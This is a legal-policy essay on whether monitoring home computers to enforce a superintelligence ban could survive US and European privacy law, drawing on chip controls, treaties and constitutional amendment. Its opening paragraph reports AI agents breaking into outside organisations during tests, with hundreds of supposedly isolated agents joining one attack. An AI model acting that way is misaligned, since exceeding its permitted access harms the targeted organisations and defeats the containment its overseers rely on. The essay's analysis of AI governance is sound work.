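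The incidents of summer 2026 would give the government its first substantial evidence of AI systems getting out of control, and a court could no longer dismiss that danger as purely hypothetical. In July, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

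Some evidence also suggests that the greatest dangers may be further away. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it arrives this century. The institute has said, however, that recent test results suggest these experts are underestimating progress. In a July 2026 study of two unpublished research questions, Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could do all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both of the agents' results. The study weakens the claim that automated research will soon remove every practical limit on who can build dangerous systems, though it does little to show that AI is safe.

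On this record, most courts would probably accept that a legislature could reasonably fear advanced AI. But the record supports regulating AI companies much more strongly than it supports monitoring homes. The summer's incidents involved leading developers' own models and testing systems, and a reporting chip in a family's laptop would not have prevented any of them.

### What would show that home computers carry the risk

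Scher and colleagues' work would be awkward for a government defending home monitoring. They write that verification is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. An owner's lawyers would ask why the state needed to monitor laptops if the ban's designers saw no need to.

The best way for a government to test the danger would be to give skilled researchers a few gaming graphics cards and a fixed period, then have independent experts measure how dangerous a system they could train. Repeating the experiment each year would show whether the danger from home computers was growing. At present, a government would have to rely on general estimates of algorithmic progress, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that much of that progress helps mainly large training runs.

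The government would also need evidence that someone was trying to use home hardware for forbidden training, such as seized computers, failed attempts, or purchases that made sense only for that purpose. Without such evidence, a court could accept that dangerous training at home was possible and still doubt that it was likely enough to justify monitoring everyone.

The government would then have to show that training was the right thing to monitor. Someone at home might do more harm by running a powerful model a company had already trained, or by altering a published one. Altering a model takes far less computing power than training it from scratch. A limit on large training runs might miss both activities. If most of the danger came from existing models, rules on releasing and securing them might reduce it more than attestation would.

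Finally, the government would need to estimate the risk that remained after it had controlled chip factories, large sellers and data centres. This risk is *q* in the expected-loss calculation, and only reducing it can justify the extra intrusion into homes. If licensing and factory checks already prevented nearly all dangerous training, judges would have little reason to accept scanning as well, even if the possible harm were very large.

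Some of this evidence might be too dangerous to publish, since proof that four gaming cards could train a deadly system might tell people how to do it. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court relied only on the public record, not the government's classified evidence. Gorsuch warned that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns, since the other side cannot rebut it, but suggested that Congress might find a fair way to handle it. A legislature that wants to use such evidence would first need to create a fair procedure, perhaps by letting lawyers and experts with security clearances challenge the evidence on owners' behalf.

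## Drafting the monitoring law most likely to survive

A court could strike down a monitoring law because of how it was written, even if the legislature had good evidence of danger. The design most likely to survive would put most duties on the companies that make and sell chips, license the few people who hold large numbers of them, and impose very little on other computer owners. Officials would need a warrant to examine anyone's machine. Each of these limits would let some offenders escape, so the legislature would have to decide how much enforcement it was willing to give up.

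### Whom to cover

A law could combine four kinds of control.

| Control | Who must comply | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for chip makers and sellers | A small number of companies | New chips without a working compute limit; suspicious sales | Chips already in use; owners who disable the limit later |
| Owner licensing | Holders of large clusters | Undeclared transfers; missing chips | Anyone below the threshold |
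| Content-free attestation | Every owner of a new computer | Disabled limits | Older computers; faked reports |
| A warrant before any examination | Officials | Evidence on a suspect's machine | Offenders whom officials have no grounds to suspect |

Rules for makers and sellers are the easiest to defend, because inspectors never enter a home. They would also help a government justify anything stricter, since a measure fails the EU Charter's necessity test if a milder one would have worked. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes building caps on computation into specialised AI chips, much as manufacturers build security features into phones. He argues that governments could enforce the caps through the handful of companies that make the chips.

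The United States may soon have a broadly similar law for exports. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify that nobody has diverted them illegally. Audits, periodic attestations and location checks would all qualify. The amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, cover computers not designed or marketed for AI data centres, or apply the rules inside the United States. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

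Such rules do little about chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline a firmware update that added monitoring. They also expect it to take another two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable government secretly trying to break them.

The main choice in owner licensing is the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty uses 16 H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes an American export rule of November 2026 under which exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. A hobbyist's lawyer would ask why an American needed a licence for about a fiftieth of that capacity. The government could answer that the export rule aims to slow foreign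 competitors, whereas a ban has to stop much smaller training runs.

The threshold should be defined by computing speed and memory, because Scher and colleagues find no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. A precise figure would help under Article 8, which requires that people can foresee how a law affects them. But offenders would also know exactly how much hardware they could hold without a licence. Under MIRI's draft, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, to catch people who assemble a cluster from separate purchases. Dealers could report unusual repeat purchases without registering every buyer.

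Some licence holders would keep their chips at home. Scher and colleagues suggest moving small clusters into larger data centres, where the owners could still use them remotely. Inspectors would then have no reason to visit their homes. But an owner forced to hand over the hardware would have a much stronger claim for compensation under the Takings Clause than one who only had to register it.

### What to collect and where to process it

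Lu ends her article on cloud companies by recommending limits on both the information that a government can request and the companies that must provide it. Reports would contain only transaction records, such as payment details, and objective measures of computing use. This would reduce the privacy and compelled-speech problems that she sees in broader demands. Lu also recommends technology that shows regulators only whether a customer is complying, and firmware that collects only what that check requires.

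She acknowledges that the scheme will be less useful to regulators if they receive less information, because the easiest things to measure may not be the best signs of danger. Someone could split a large training run into smaller jobs that each fall below the reporting threshold, and some harmful models need little computing power.

For home computers, the law should limit collection to the three facts in a status attestation: the machine's identity, its firmware version and whether the compute limit is active. A monthly report at a random hour would be easiest to defend under both *Naperville* and the Charter. The drawbacks are that the agency would learn nothing about how people used computers whose limits were active, and might not discover a disabled limit for a month.

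#### Privacy-preserving verification

Computers could do much of the checking themselves and disclose only the result. A *zero-knowledge proof*, for example, lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, placed beside an AI chip, that could compare the chip's memory with the work its operator had declared. The processor could confirm a match without disclosing the memory's contents.

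They also describe a method that requires no access to code. Engineers would limit how fast a group of chips could exchange data with the outside world. The connection would be fast enough to send out a model's written answers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Manufacturers might adapt this to gaming cards by limiting how fast the cards can exchange data with each other. Owners would not have to report anything, but the limit would not prevent training on a single card.

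Scher and Thiergart think the great majority of these methods need years of research before they are ready. They also think inspectors would struggle to identify training from outside signals such as power use if a well-resourced government were trying to hide it.

Simpler monitoring of data centres already exists. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and lets Nvidia verify the chips' identity and location during American government inspections. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads operating data and sends it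 to Nvidia's cloud service. The two newest generations of supported chips can also produce a signed statement about their hardware and configuration. TecnoAndroid notes that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

A home system would also have to deal with computers that stopped reporting. The agency can notice a missing report only if someone keeps a list of the machines that should report. An independent register could keep this list, check the reports and give the agency only the identity codes of machines that failed the check or did not report. The agency would then receive nothing about most owners, but it could not search old reports for patterns, such as a group of machines whose limits had all turned off on the same day.

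#### Why the statute must also restrict later use

A chip designed to report only one fact could report others after a firmware update. Even if its makers sealed it against updates, a later government could require a different chip in new computers. Cryptography can keep a file secret, but it can't stop officials from finding new uses for the reports they are supposed to receive. For example, the internet connection a report came from might help immigration officers find someone, or help a tax office show that a supposedly empty flat was occupied.

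The statute should list every fact that a report may contain, forbid all other uses and set a date for deletion. Adding a fact to the list should require a new legislative vote, and owners should be able to sue over misuse. These rules would help the statute meet Article 8's requirement of protection against arbitrary power and the Charter's requirement that the law itself define the intrusion. They would also prevent the agency from quickly changing its questions when people found a way around the limit.

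### Who may see the reports

The agency that receives the reports should have no power to prosecute and should not share routine reports with the police. That would help the law avoid the result in *Ferguson*, the hospital drug-testing case. Buyers' names should stay in a separate register, as the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on IP addresses suggests.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has useful rules for officials who review the data used in large training runs. It would require supervision and logging of their access, along with safeguards against copying and unauthorised disclosure, and would bar inspectors from removing storage devices from the site. A monitoring law could require similar logs whenever an official linked an identity code to a name, and let an independent auditor examine the logs.

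A complete ban on using reports as evidence would leave the agency almost powerless against someone who ignored every notice. A compromise would let the agency take a report to a judge only after a further check had confirmed the problem and the owner had failed to fix it. Prosecutors could use the report in a case about the compute limit, but neither they nor the police could use it to investigate other crimes. The compromise would weaken the government's argument that the programme was not ordinary policing, though much less than automatic sharing would.

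### What should follow a positive report

The consequences of a report should depend on how likely it is to be correct. Suppose 200 million computers are monitored and 100 of them belong to violators. The system detects 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of lawful computers. It would produce 99 correct reports and about 20,000 false ones, so only about one report in 200 would be correct.

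Before any report, the chance that a particular computer belongs to a violator is one in two million. A violator's machine is 9,900 times as likely as a lawful one to trigger a report (99 per cent against 0.01 per cent), but a report still raises the probability to only about half of one per cent. If there were 10,000 violators instead of 100, about one report in three would be correct. The agency would therefore need to know roughly how common violations were before it could tell a judge how likely a report was to be correct.

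#### Probable cause and proportionality

The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car where police had found cocaine, although no evidence showed whose it was. A chance of one in 200 is far lower than one in three. A judge who granted warrants on the first report alone would authorise about 200 searches of innocent people for every search of an offender.

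The government could cite *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which the Court accepted a trained drug dog's alert as grounds to search a truck. But police use dogs on relatively few vehicles, often ones they have already stopped for another reason. A system that checks 200 million computers could produce mostly false alarms even if it were more accurate than a dog.

Under the European proportionality test, judges would consider both the number of mistakes and what happened to the people affected. The Court of Justice tolerated a high error rate in air-passenger screening, as long as officials reviewed each match. Judges might accept sending 20,000 innocent owners a letter asking them to check their computers, but they would not accept searching those owners' homes. If each monthly round wrongly flagged a different set of machines, there would be about 240,000 false reports a year.

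#### Adding a second check

The agency could first ask the owner to repair the computer and have an approved technician confirm that the limit worked. Huizenga proposes a similar protection for exported chips, under which the rules would have to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before exporters had to report a failed check.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the technician confirms 99 per cent of the violators and 1 per cent of the false alarms. About 98 violators and 200 innocent owners would remain, so roughly one confirmed report in three would be correct. A judge might then grant a warrant, especially if the owner had also refused to repair the machine or had bought an unusual amount of hardware.

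The second check helps this much only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If a firmware fault caused 5 per cent of the original false reports and also caused the technician's equipment to give the same wrong result, 1,000 innocent owners would fail both checks. The technician's other mistakes would bring the total to 1,190, and only about one confirmed report in 13 would be correct. Running the same software twice could be even less useful. The technician should therefore examine the hardware by another method.

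A repair notice would also warn real offenders. They could restore the limit until the technician had finished, or move the chips elsewhere. The agency would have to accept sometimes stopping a violation without catching the person responsible.

### How owners can contest a report and when the law expires

The law should give an owner the reason for a notice, the technical record behind it and enough time to challenge it before an independent judge. *Patel* calls for such a review before any punishment, and *Camenzind* calls for a remedy after a search, so it should let owners challenge an inspection at both stages.

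The delay would be less risky than the agency might fear. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s could complete only about 4 per cent of a prohibited training run during a 30-day pause for review. A single gaming card would complete much less in the same time. If better algorithms made small training runs dangerous, a month's delay would be riskier, so the law could let a judge order an immediate halt when the agency had specific evidence about a particular machine.

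The law should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps three years, unless the legislature votes to renew it. Before that vote, the agency should publish how many reports it received, how many were false and whether it found any dangerous training. This record would help judges decide whether the monitoring was still necessary. An end date would be especially important if a government relied on the Charter's national-security exception, which covers only temporary orders. In the United States, an end date would help the government present the monitoring as a response to a particular danger rather than as permanent policing.

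An expiry date can end a surveillance power, as it did when Congress let the expanded power to demand business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapse in March 2020. Manufacturers could design the reporting chip to stop unless it received a signed renewal, so that monitoring would end in practice as well as in law. But the government could lose the system because of an unrelated political dispute, and a patient offender could wait for it to end.

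### Comparing the four measures

The table assumes that the legislature has made these drafting choices wherever they fit the measure, and that the monitoring is a continuing programme rather than a response to a brief emergency.

| Measure | Fourth Amendment | Article 8 of the Convention | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner licensing | **Likely lawful** for businesses: regulated trade and narrow inspections. Home visits need consent or a warrant. | **Likely lawful**: a small register with limited, reviewable inspections. | **Likely lawful**: mostly identity data about people who chose unusual equipment. |
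| Status attestation | **Doubtful**: probably a search of every home without suspicion, though a narrow one. | **Likely lawful** if the agency deletes routine reports quickly and the chip accepts no other commands. | **Doubtful**: little data, but from everyone, and sent automatically to the state. |
| Workload scanning | **Likely unlawful**: software examines everything on a home computer. | **Likely unlawful**: access to everyone's content and a security risk for all users. | **Likely unlawful**: general examination of content fails strict necessity. |
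| Compulsory inspection | **Likely unlawful**: officials search homes or files without individual grounds. | **Likely unlawful**: too intrusive for people under no suspicion. | **Likely unlawful** where the Charter applies: no individual reason for a judge to assess. |

Requiring a warrant based on individual suspicion would make it lawful to examine some computers, but the programme would no longer cover people whom nobody suspected. A scanner that ran only on a suspect's machine under a judge's order would be much easier to defend than one that ran on every computer.

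Because some of the measures are much more likely to survive than others, a legislature should put each one in a separate part of the law and state that the others can operate without it. Otherwise a court that rejected scanning might also have to stop the licensing of large clusters. It would be safer still to leave scanning out of the law.

### Common drafting errors

A monitoring law that doesn't mention the police may still let them obtain the reports if a general law allows government bodies to share evidence of crime. The drafters need to exclude such sharing expressly.

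Open-ended purposes cause similar trouble. A clause that allows monitoring for "AI safety, public protection and related purposes" would give judges no clear aim to test necessity against. It would also let the agency look for copyright infringement or extremist material. A safer clause would name the compute limit as the only subject of monitoring.

Owners need an independent decision before the penalty, and a judge must be able to examine the technical evidence. A complaint to the agency that issued the notice would give them little protection, as would a court hearing held only after they have paid the fine.

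Without an expiry date, monitoring meant to be temporary would continue until enough legislators voted to repeal the law. Requiring a review every few years would not solve this, because the monitoring would continue even if the review was late or the reviewers recommended ending it.

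## Changing the legal foundations: treaties and constitutional amendment

Careful drafting probably could not make workload scanning or compulsory inspection lawful. A government that still wanted them would have to change the law that judges apply. It might start with a treaty, since a ban would need other countries' cooperation anyway, but American and European judges have refused to let international agreements override constitutional rights. In the United States, only a constitutional amendment could do that.

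### What a treaty adds in American law

The president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and a treaty can give Congress power that it would otherwise lack. In 1913, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal judges held that this was a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to implement it. He also noted that this treaty did not conflict with any express prohibition in the Constitution.

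The Fourth Amendment is an express prohibition, so the more important case for computer owners is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at an airbase in England. A military court tried her without a jury, and the government defended the trial partly by citing an agreement with Britain. The Supreme Court ruled for Covert. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds, but a majority adopted Black's statement in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies even though a treaty requires governments to protect the dignity of foreign missions.

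Under *Bond v. United States* (2014), a law that implements a treaty reaches ordinary local crimes only if Congress clearly says so. Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant, and she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and door handle. The friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices ruled for her. Six held that Congress had not clearly said it wanted the law to cover crimes like hers. The other three thought that applying the law to Bond was unconstitutional, and two of them rejected Holmes's reasoning in *Holland*.

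Congress could probably implement a superintelligence treaty without relying on *Holland*, because it can already regulate interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress forbid even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Computers and chips are an easier case because they belong to a national market. After *Bond*, a law implementing the treaty should still state plainly that it covers privately owned computers.

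The treaty would be more useful as evidence that the monitoring was needed. An owner could no longer object that foreign developers would build superintelligence whatever Americans did. Judges might also defer more to the government on a matter of foreign policy, as they did in the TikTok case. But the Court said in *Boos* that a treaty does not automatically make the government's interest compelling, and even a compelling interest does not make it reasonable to search every home.

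Under international law, a country cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own constitution. If the United States promised to scan every home computer and its courts stopped the scanning, the other parties could accuse it of breaking the treaty and might stop complying themselves. A well-drafted treaty would therefore promise only what American courts were likely to allow.

### Surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

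Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, faced the same difficulty. They wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere at short notice, but some countries' constitutions limited searches.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member that suspects a breach can demand a *challenge inspection* of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The convention's executive council has 12 hours to block an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

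The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its annex on verification, sets the timetable for these inspections. The accused country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It then has up to 36 hours to take them to the site, and the two sides can argue about the site's boundary for another 72 hours. The country must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, so it could have about five days' warning. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they can't check people leaving the site or their private cars.

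That delay matters less for chemical weapons than it would for AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take wipe and soil samples, which may reveal what workers have removed. Someone with a forbidden AI model could copy it to a small drive, erase the original and take the chips away in a car.

Paragraph 41 of the annex requires a country to allow "the greatest degree of access", but lets it take account of its constitutional duties on property rights and on searches and seizures. The country may not use this exception to conceal a violation. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way, such as letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

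The annex also lets the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering computers or logging them off. An AI treaty could not simply copy that rule, because inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. Negotiators would need a substitute, such as letting inspectors check the chips and firmware without opening any files.

"Any facility or location" in theory includes a house, but the procedure suits factories and military bases, which have fences, vehicle gates and site managers. The boundary must run at least ten metres outside any building, so on a street of terraced houses it would include the neighbours' homes. The convention's routine inspections cover sites connected with listed chemicals or chemical production, and it has no programme for checking households.

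When the OPCW published its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* in July 2025, no member had ever requested such an inspection. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, has instead arranged special missions to countries including Syria. Nobody therefore knows how paragraph 41 would work if a government limited access and its accuser suspected it of hiding something.

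### The warrants that the United States added

Besides relying on paragraph 41, the U.S. Senate (1997) barred the president from completing ratification until he certified that inspectors would need a warrant whenever an owner withheld consent. Another condition stated that nothing in the convention requires or authorises action prohibited by the Constitution "as interpreted by the United States". President Bill Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, welcomed the 74–26 vote and promised to carry out all 28 conditions.

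The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* still argued that the treaty undermined the Fourth Amendment and that the warrant rule was a compromise two Republican senators had forced on Clinton. But the treaty already allowed such a rule, so the United States could adopt it without renegotiating.

Congress set out the procedure in a 1998 implementing act, now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the requirements for going ahead depend on the type of inspection.

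For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, much like the area warrants for housing inspections. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site has to report its chemicals and that the convention's organisation selected it properly. A computer selects some plants at random. The act also limits most kinds of plant to one routine inspection a year, and the whole country to 20 a year at plants that handle the least restricted chemicals.

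For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and they must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons. The warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

This arrangement would suit owner licensing well. A holder of many AI chips could declare them and accept occasional routine visits under an administrative warrant, as a chemical company does. But the arrangement gives almost no support to compulsory inspection of home computers. It allows only 20 random visits a year, which is far short of a right to examine every machine in the country, and its stricter procedure begins with a specific accusation.

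The American rules also weaken the treaty. An accusing country might have learned of a secret project from a spy and be unwilling to show its evidence to an American judge, who could then refuse the warrant. The act also lets the president reject any inspection that might threaten national security. Other governments can do the same, so a country that insists on these protections will find it harder to inspect its rivals.

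An AI treaty might be weaker still. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow a challenge inspection only if a majority of a 15-member council approved it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Requiring approval would screen out malicious requests but might also protect a country with powerful friends. The draft is meant as an illustration and acknowledges that it was written with little knowledge of international law.

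### International search warrants for AI research

In his June 2026 paper on enforcing a research ban, Scher proposes international warrants to search suspects' property, files and computers. A judge accepted by the host country could approve each search. Scher wants an international body involved because national police might go easy on their own researchers, while foreign inspectors might go too far. To prevent tip-offs, he suggests giving short notice, as in challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

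These warrants would be much easier to defend than compulsory inspection because they would target particular suspects. They might also be enough for most purposes. Scher informally guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. People working with few resources would probably progress slowly, if at all. Investigators would be looking for a few people, many of whom would leave notes and records of their experiments.

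It is uncertain whether an international judge could issue a valid warrant in the United States. The Supreme Court has allowed court clerks to issue some arrest warrants, provided the clerks are neutral and able to recognise probable cause. A respected foreign judge could meet that standard. But a judge who authorises a search of an American home is exercising American government power, and the Constitution separately limits who may exercise it. It would be safer for an American judge to issue a second warrant after the international judge had approved the request.

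A second warrant would make the search somewhat less secret, since more officials would know about it. The 1998 act's requirement to ask for consent would be a bigger problem. Asking lets a chemical company cooperate, but it would give someone with a forbidden model time to destroy it. A law on AI research should let officials go straight to a judge when they have probable cause.

Scher is broadly right that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse an inspection. But paragraph 41 lets a country limit what inspectors see, and American law lets an owner insist on a warrant and the president turn the inspectors away. An AI treaty that depended on truly compulsory searches would therefore go further than its main precedent.

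### Why a treaty would not settle the matter in Europe

Under the United Nations Charter, obligations to the UN take priority over other treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights. European courts have nevertheless reviewed measures that governments took to obey the UN Security Council. Those cases involved a harder conflict than an AI treaty would create.

In 2001, the EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a Security Council committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. It held that an international agreement cannot override the fundamental rights on which the EU's legal order rests. The Court reviewed only the EU regulation that put the Security Council's resolution into effect, not the resolution itself.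 It left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure.

The Strasbourg court took a different approach in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016). A Security Council resolution had ordered countries to seize the assets of senior members of Saddam Hussein's government. Switzerland moved to confiscate money belonging to Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the Council had listed as a former finance chief of the Iraqi secret services. Swiss judges checked that his name was on the list but refused to consider whether it belonged there. The Grand Chamber found, by fifteen votes to two, that this violated his right to a court. It reasoned that the resolution did not expressly forbid judicial review, so Swiss judges should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary.

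*Al-Dulimi* leaves open what would happen if a resolution expressly forbade review. An ordinary treaty on superintelligence would be in a weaker position than such a resolution, because it would lack the priority that the UN Charter gives to Security Council decisions. Under *Kadi*, an EU regulation implementing the treaty would have to satisfy the Charter of Fundamental Rights like any other.

A treaty would still help a European government's case. The country would no longer be acting alone, as Britain was in *Marper*, and it could more easily show that milder national measures would not work. But the judges would weigh both points as part of the usual proportionality test, and the treaty would not make a scanner less intrusive.

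### Changing the EU treaties or leaving the Convention

The EU Charter has the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties. Weakening it would require an amendment agreed by all 27 governments and ratified by each country under its own rules. In Ireland, that would probably mean a referendum. Irish voters rejected the last major revision, the Lisbon Treaty, in 2008 and accepted it the following year after their government obtained assurances.

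Governments could instead add a protocol exempting AI monitoring from the Charter. It would need the same unanimous support and very clear wording. In the Lisbon negotiations, Britain and Poland obtained a protocol on the Charter, which some politicians called an opt-out. The Court of Justice held in 2011 that the protocol did not exempt either country from the Charter.

Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights is simpler. A country can leave by giving six months' notice, although it remains answerable for what it did before it left. Greece left in 1970 under its military government and rejoined after that government fell. Russia ceased to be a party in September 2022, but the court could still rule in *Podchasov* on an order from 2017.

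An EU member would gain little by leaving the Convention, because the EU Charter gives matching rights at least the same protection. Britain would gain more, because if it left and repealed the Human Rights Act, its judges would have no general power to overturn an Act of Parliament that ordered monitoring. However, the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland promises people there access to the courts for breaches of the Convention. Britain would also remain bound by the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy and has no procedure for withdrawal. But no court can enforce the Covenant as the Strasbourg court enforces the Convention.

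Most governments would also lose far more by leaving the Convention than they would gain from one monitoring law, because the Convention protects people against torture, unfair trials and censorship as well as surveillance. A government worried about a temporary emergency could derogate from Article 8 and remain bound by the rest of the Convention.

National constitutions would still apply, and some of them restrict what amendments can change. In 1998, Germany amended its Basic Law to let police plant microphones in homes when investigating serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the amendment in 2004 but struck down much of the law implementing it. No amendment can remove the Basic Law's protection of human dignity, and the court held that this protection shields a core of private life from all state surveillance. Police therefore had to stop listening when a conversation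 became intimate. Workload scanning would be hard to reconcile with that ruling, because a scanner must examine a file to detect whether it is intimate.

### Amending the American Constitution

Article V of the US Constitution sets out how to amend it. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Two-thirds of the states (34) can also require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, though they have never done so. Three-quarters of the states (38) must then ratify the proposal, so any 13 states can block it, regardless of their population. The president has no vote or veto.

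Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states, which have ratified 27. Ratification can be fast when support is broad, as in 1971, when the states took just over three months to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. But fewer than the required 38 states had ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1972, when its extended deadline passed in 1982. An amendment allowing compulsory monitoring of computers would face opposition from gun owners, civil-liberties groups and technology companies, and legislators in states such as Montana have already voted for a right to compute.

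Supporters would also need to word the amendment carefully, because one that only banned superintelligence, or gave Congress the power to ban it, would leave the Fourth Amendment unchanged.

### How Prohibition affected the law on searches

Americans have already tried a constitutional ban on something people could make at home. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in January 1919, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. It did not mention searches, and courts continued to apply the Fourth Amendment.

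Congress even gave homes extra protection. A family could go on drinking liquor it had stored at home before the ban. The Volstead Act, which enforced the ban, allowed a warrant to search a private dwelling only if someone was selling liquor there or using part of it for business. In 1921, Congress made it a crime for federal officers to search a home without a warrant. In *Taylor v. United States* (1932), agents smelled whisky in a garage beside a house and broke in at night. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the agents had plenty of time to get a warrant first.

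Prohibition changed search law considerably outside the home. In 1921, federal agents in Michigan recognised George Carroll and another man who had earlier offered to sell them whisky. They stopped the men's car, tore open a seat and found 68 bottles. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Court upheld the search, holding that officers with probable cause may search a car without a warrant because the driver could leave before a judge signed one. Police still use this exception every day. But Chief Justice William Howard Taft also wrote that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to let agents stop every car on the chance of finding liquor, which is much the same as the objection to monitoring every computer.

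*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) had worse consequences for privacy. Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, and agents enforcing Prohibition tapped his telephone lines for months from outside his property. The Court held, 5–4, that this was not a search because the agents had not entered his house or taken anything. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in dissent that the government might one day find ways to copy papers from a locked drawer without opening it. The states repealed Prohibition in 1933, but the Court did not abandon *Olmstead* until *Katz* in 1967.

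A superintelligence ban could have similar side effects. Judges who feared AI and had no clear amendment to apply might rule that a report from a home computer is not a search. Later governments could rely on that ruling to collect other information from people's devices, even if the ban had ended.

### Writing an exception for computers

An explicit amendment would avoid that danger. It could allow Congress to require status attestation "notwithstanding the Fourth Amendment", but forbid the government to collect anything more or to use the reports for other purposes. An ordinary law could set the same limits, but a later Congress could repeal them. If they were in the Constitution, 38 states would have to ratify any change.

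Such an amendment would also have the consent of far more people than a court ruling would. Monitoring would affect nearly everyone, possibly for decades. If the danger is great enough to justify it, supporters should be able to persuade most of the country. If they cannot, that is a good reason for a majority of five judges not to authorize it.

The main objection is that an amendment would make general surveillance seem normal. For the first time, the Constitution would explicitly allow the government to put a reporting device in every home. Campaigners against terrorism or child abuse could then argue that their causes justify the same monitoring, and the chips and the agency would already exist. This could also weaken privacy protection under the *Katz* test, which depends on what expectations of privacy society considers reasonable, because people who had grown up with reporting computers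 might expect less privacy.

Supporters could reply that naming one exception implies there are no others. Judges often read legal texts that way, and an amendment could say so explicitly. That would probably restrain the courts, but it would not stop voters and politicians from becoming used to the idea.

An amendment could confine status attestation to a short list of permitted facts, but attestation has some chance of surviving legal challenge without one. Workload scanning and compulsory inspection would need an amendment, and no similar list could confine them, because the text would have to let the state's software or officials look through everything on a private computer. The public would have to trust them to ignore most of what they saw.

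An amendment would also be hard to undo. Americans have repealed only one, the Eighteenth, almost 15 years after ratifying it. If experts later found a way to make superintelligence safe, or found that monitoring homes did not work, 13 states could still block repeal of the amendment. Drafters could avoid this by giving the amendment an expiry date, so that its supporters would need 38 states to renew it.
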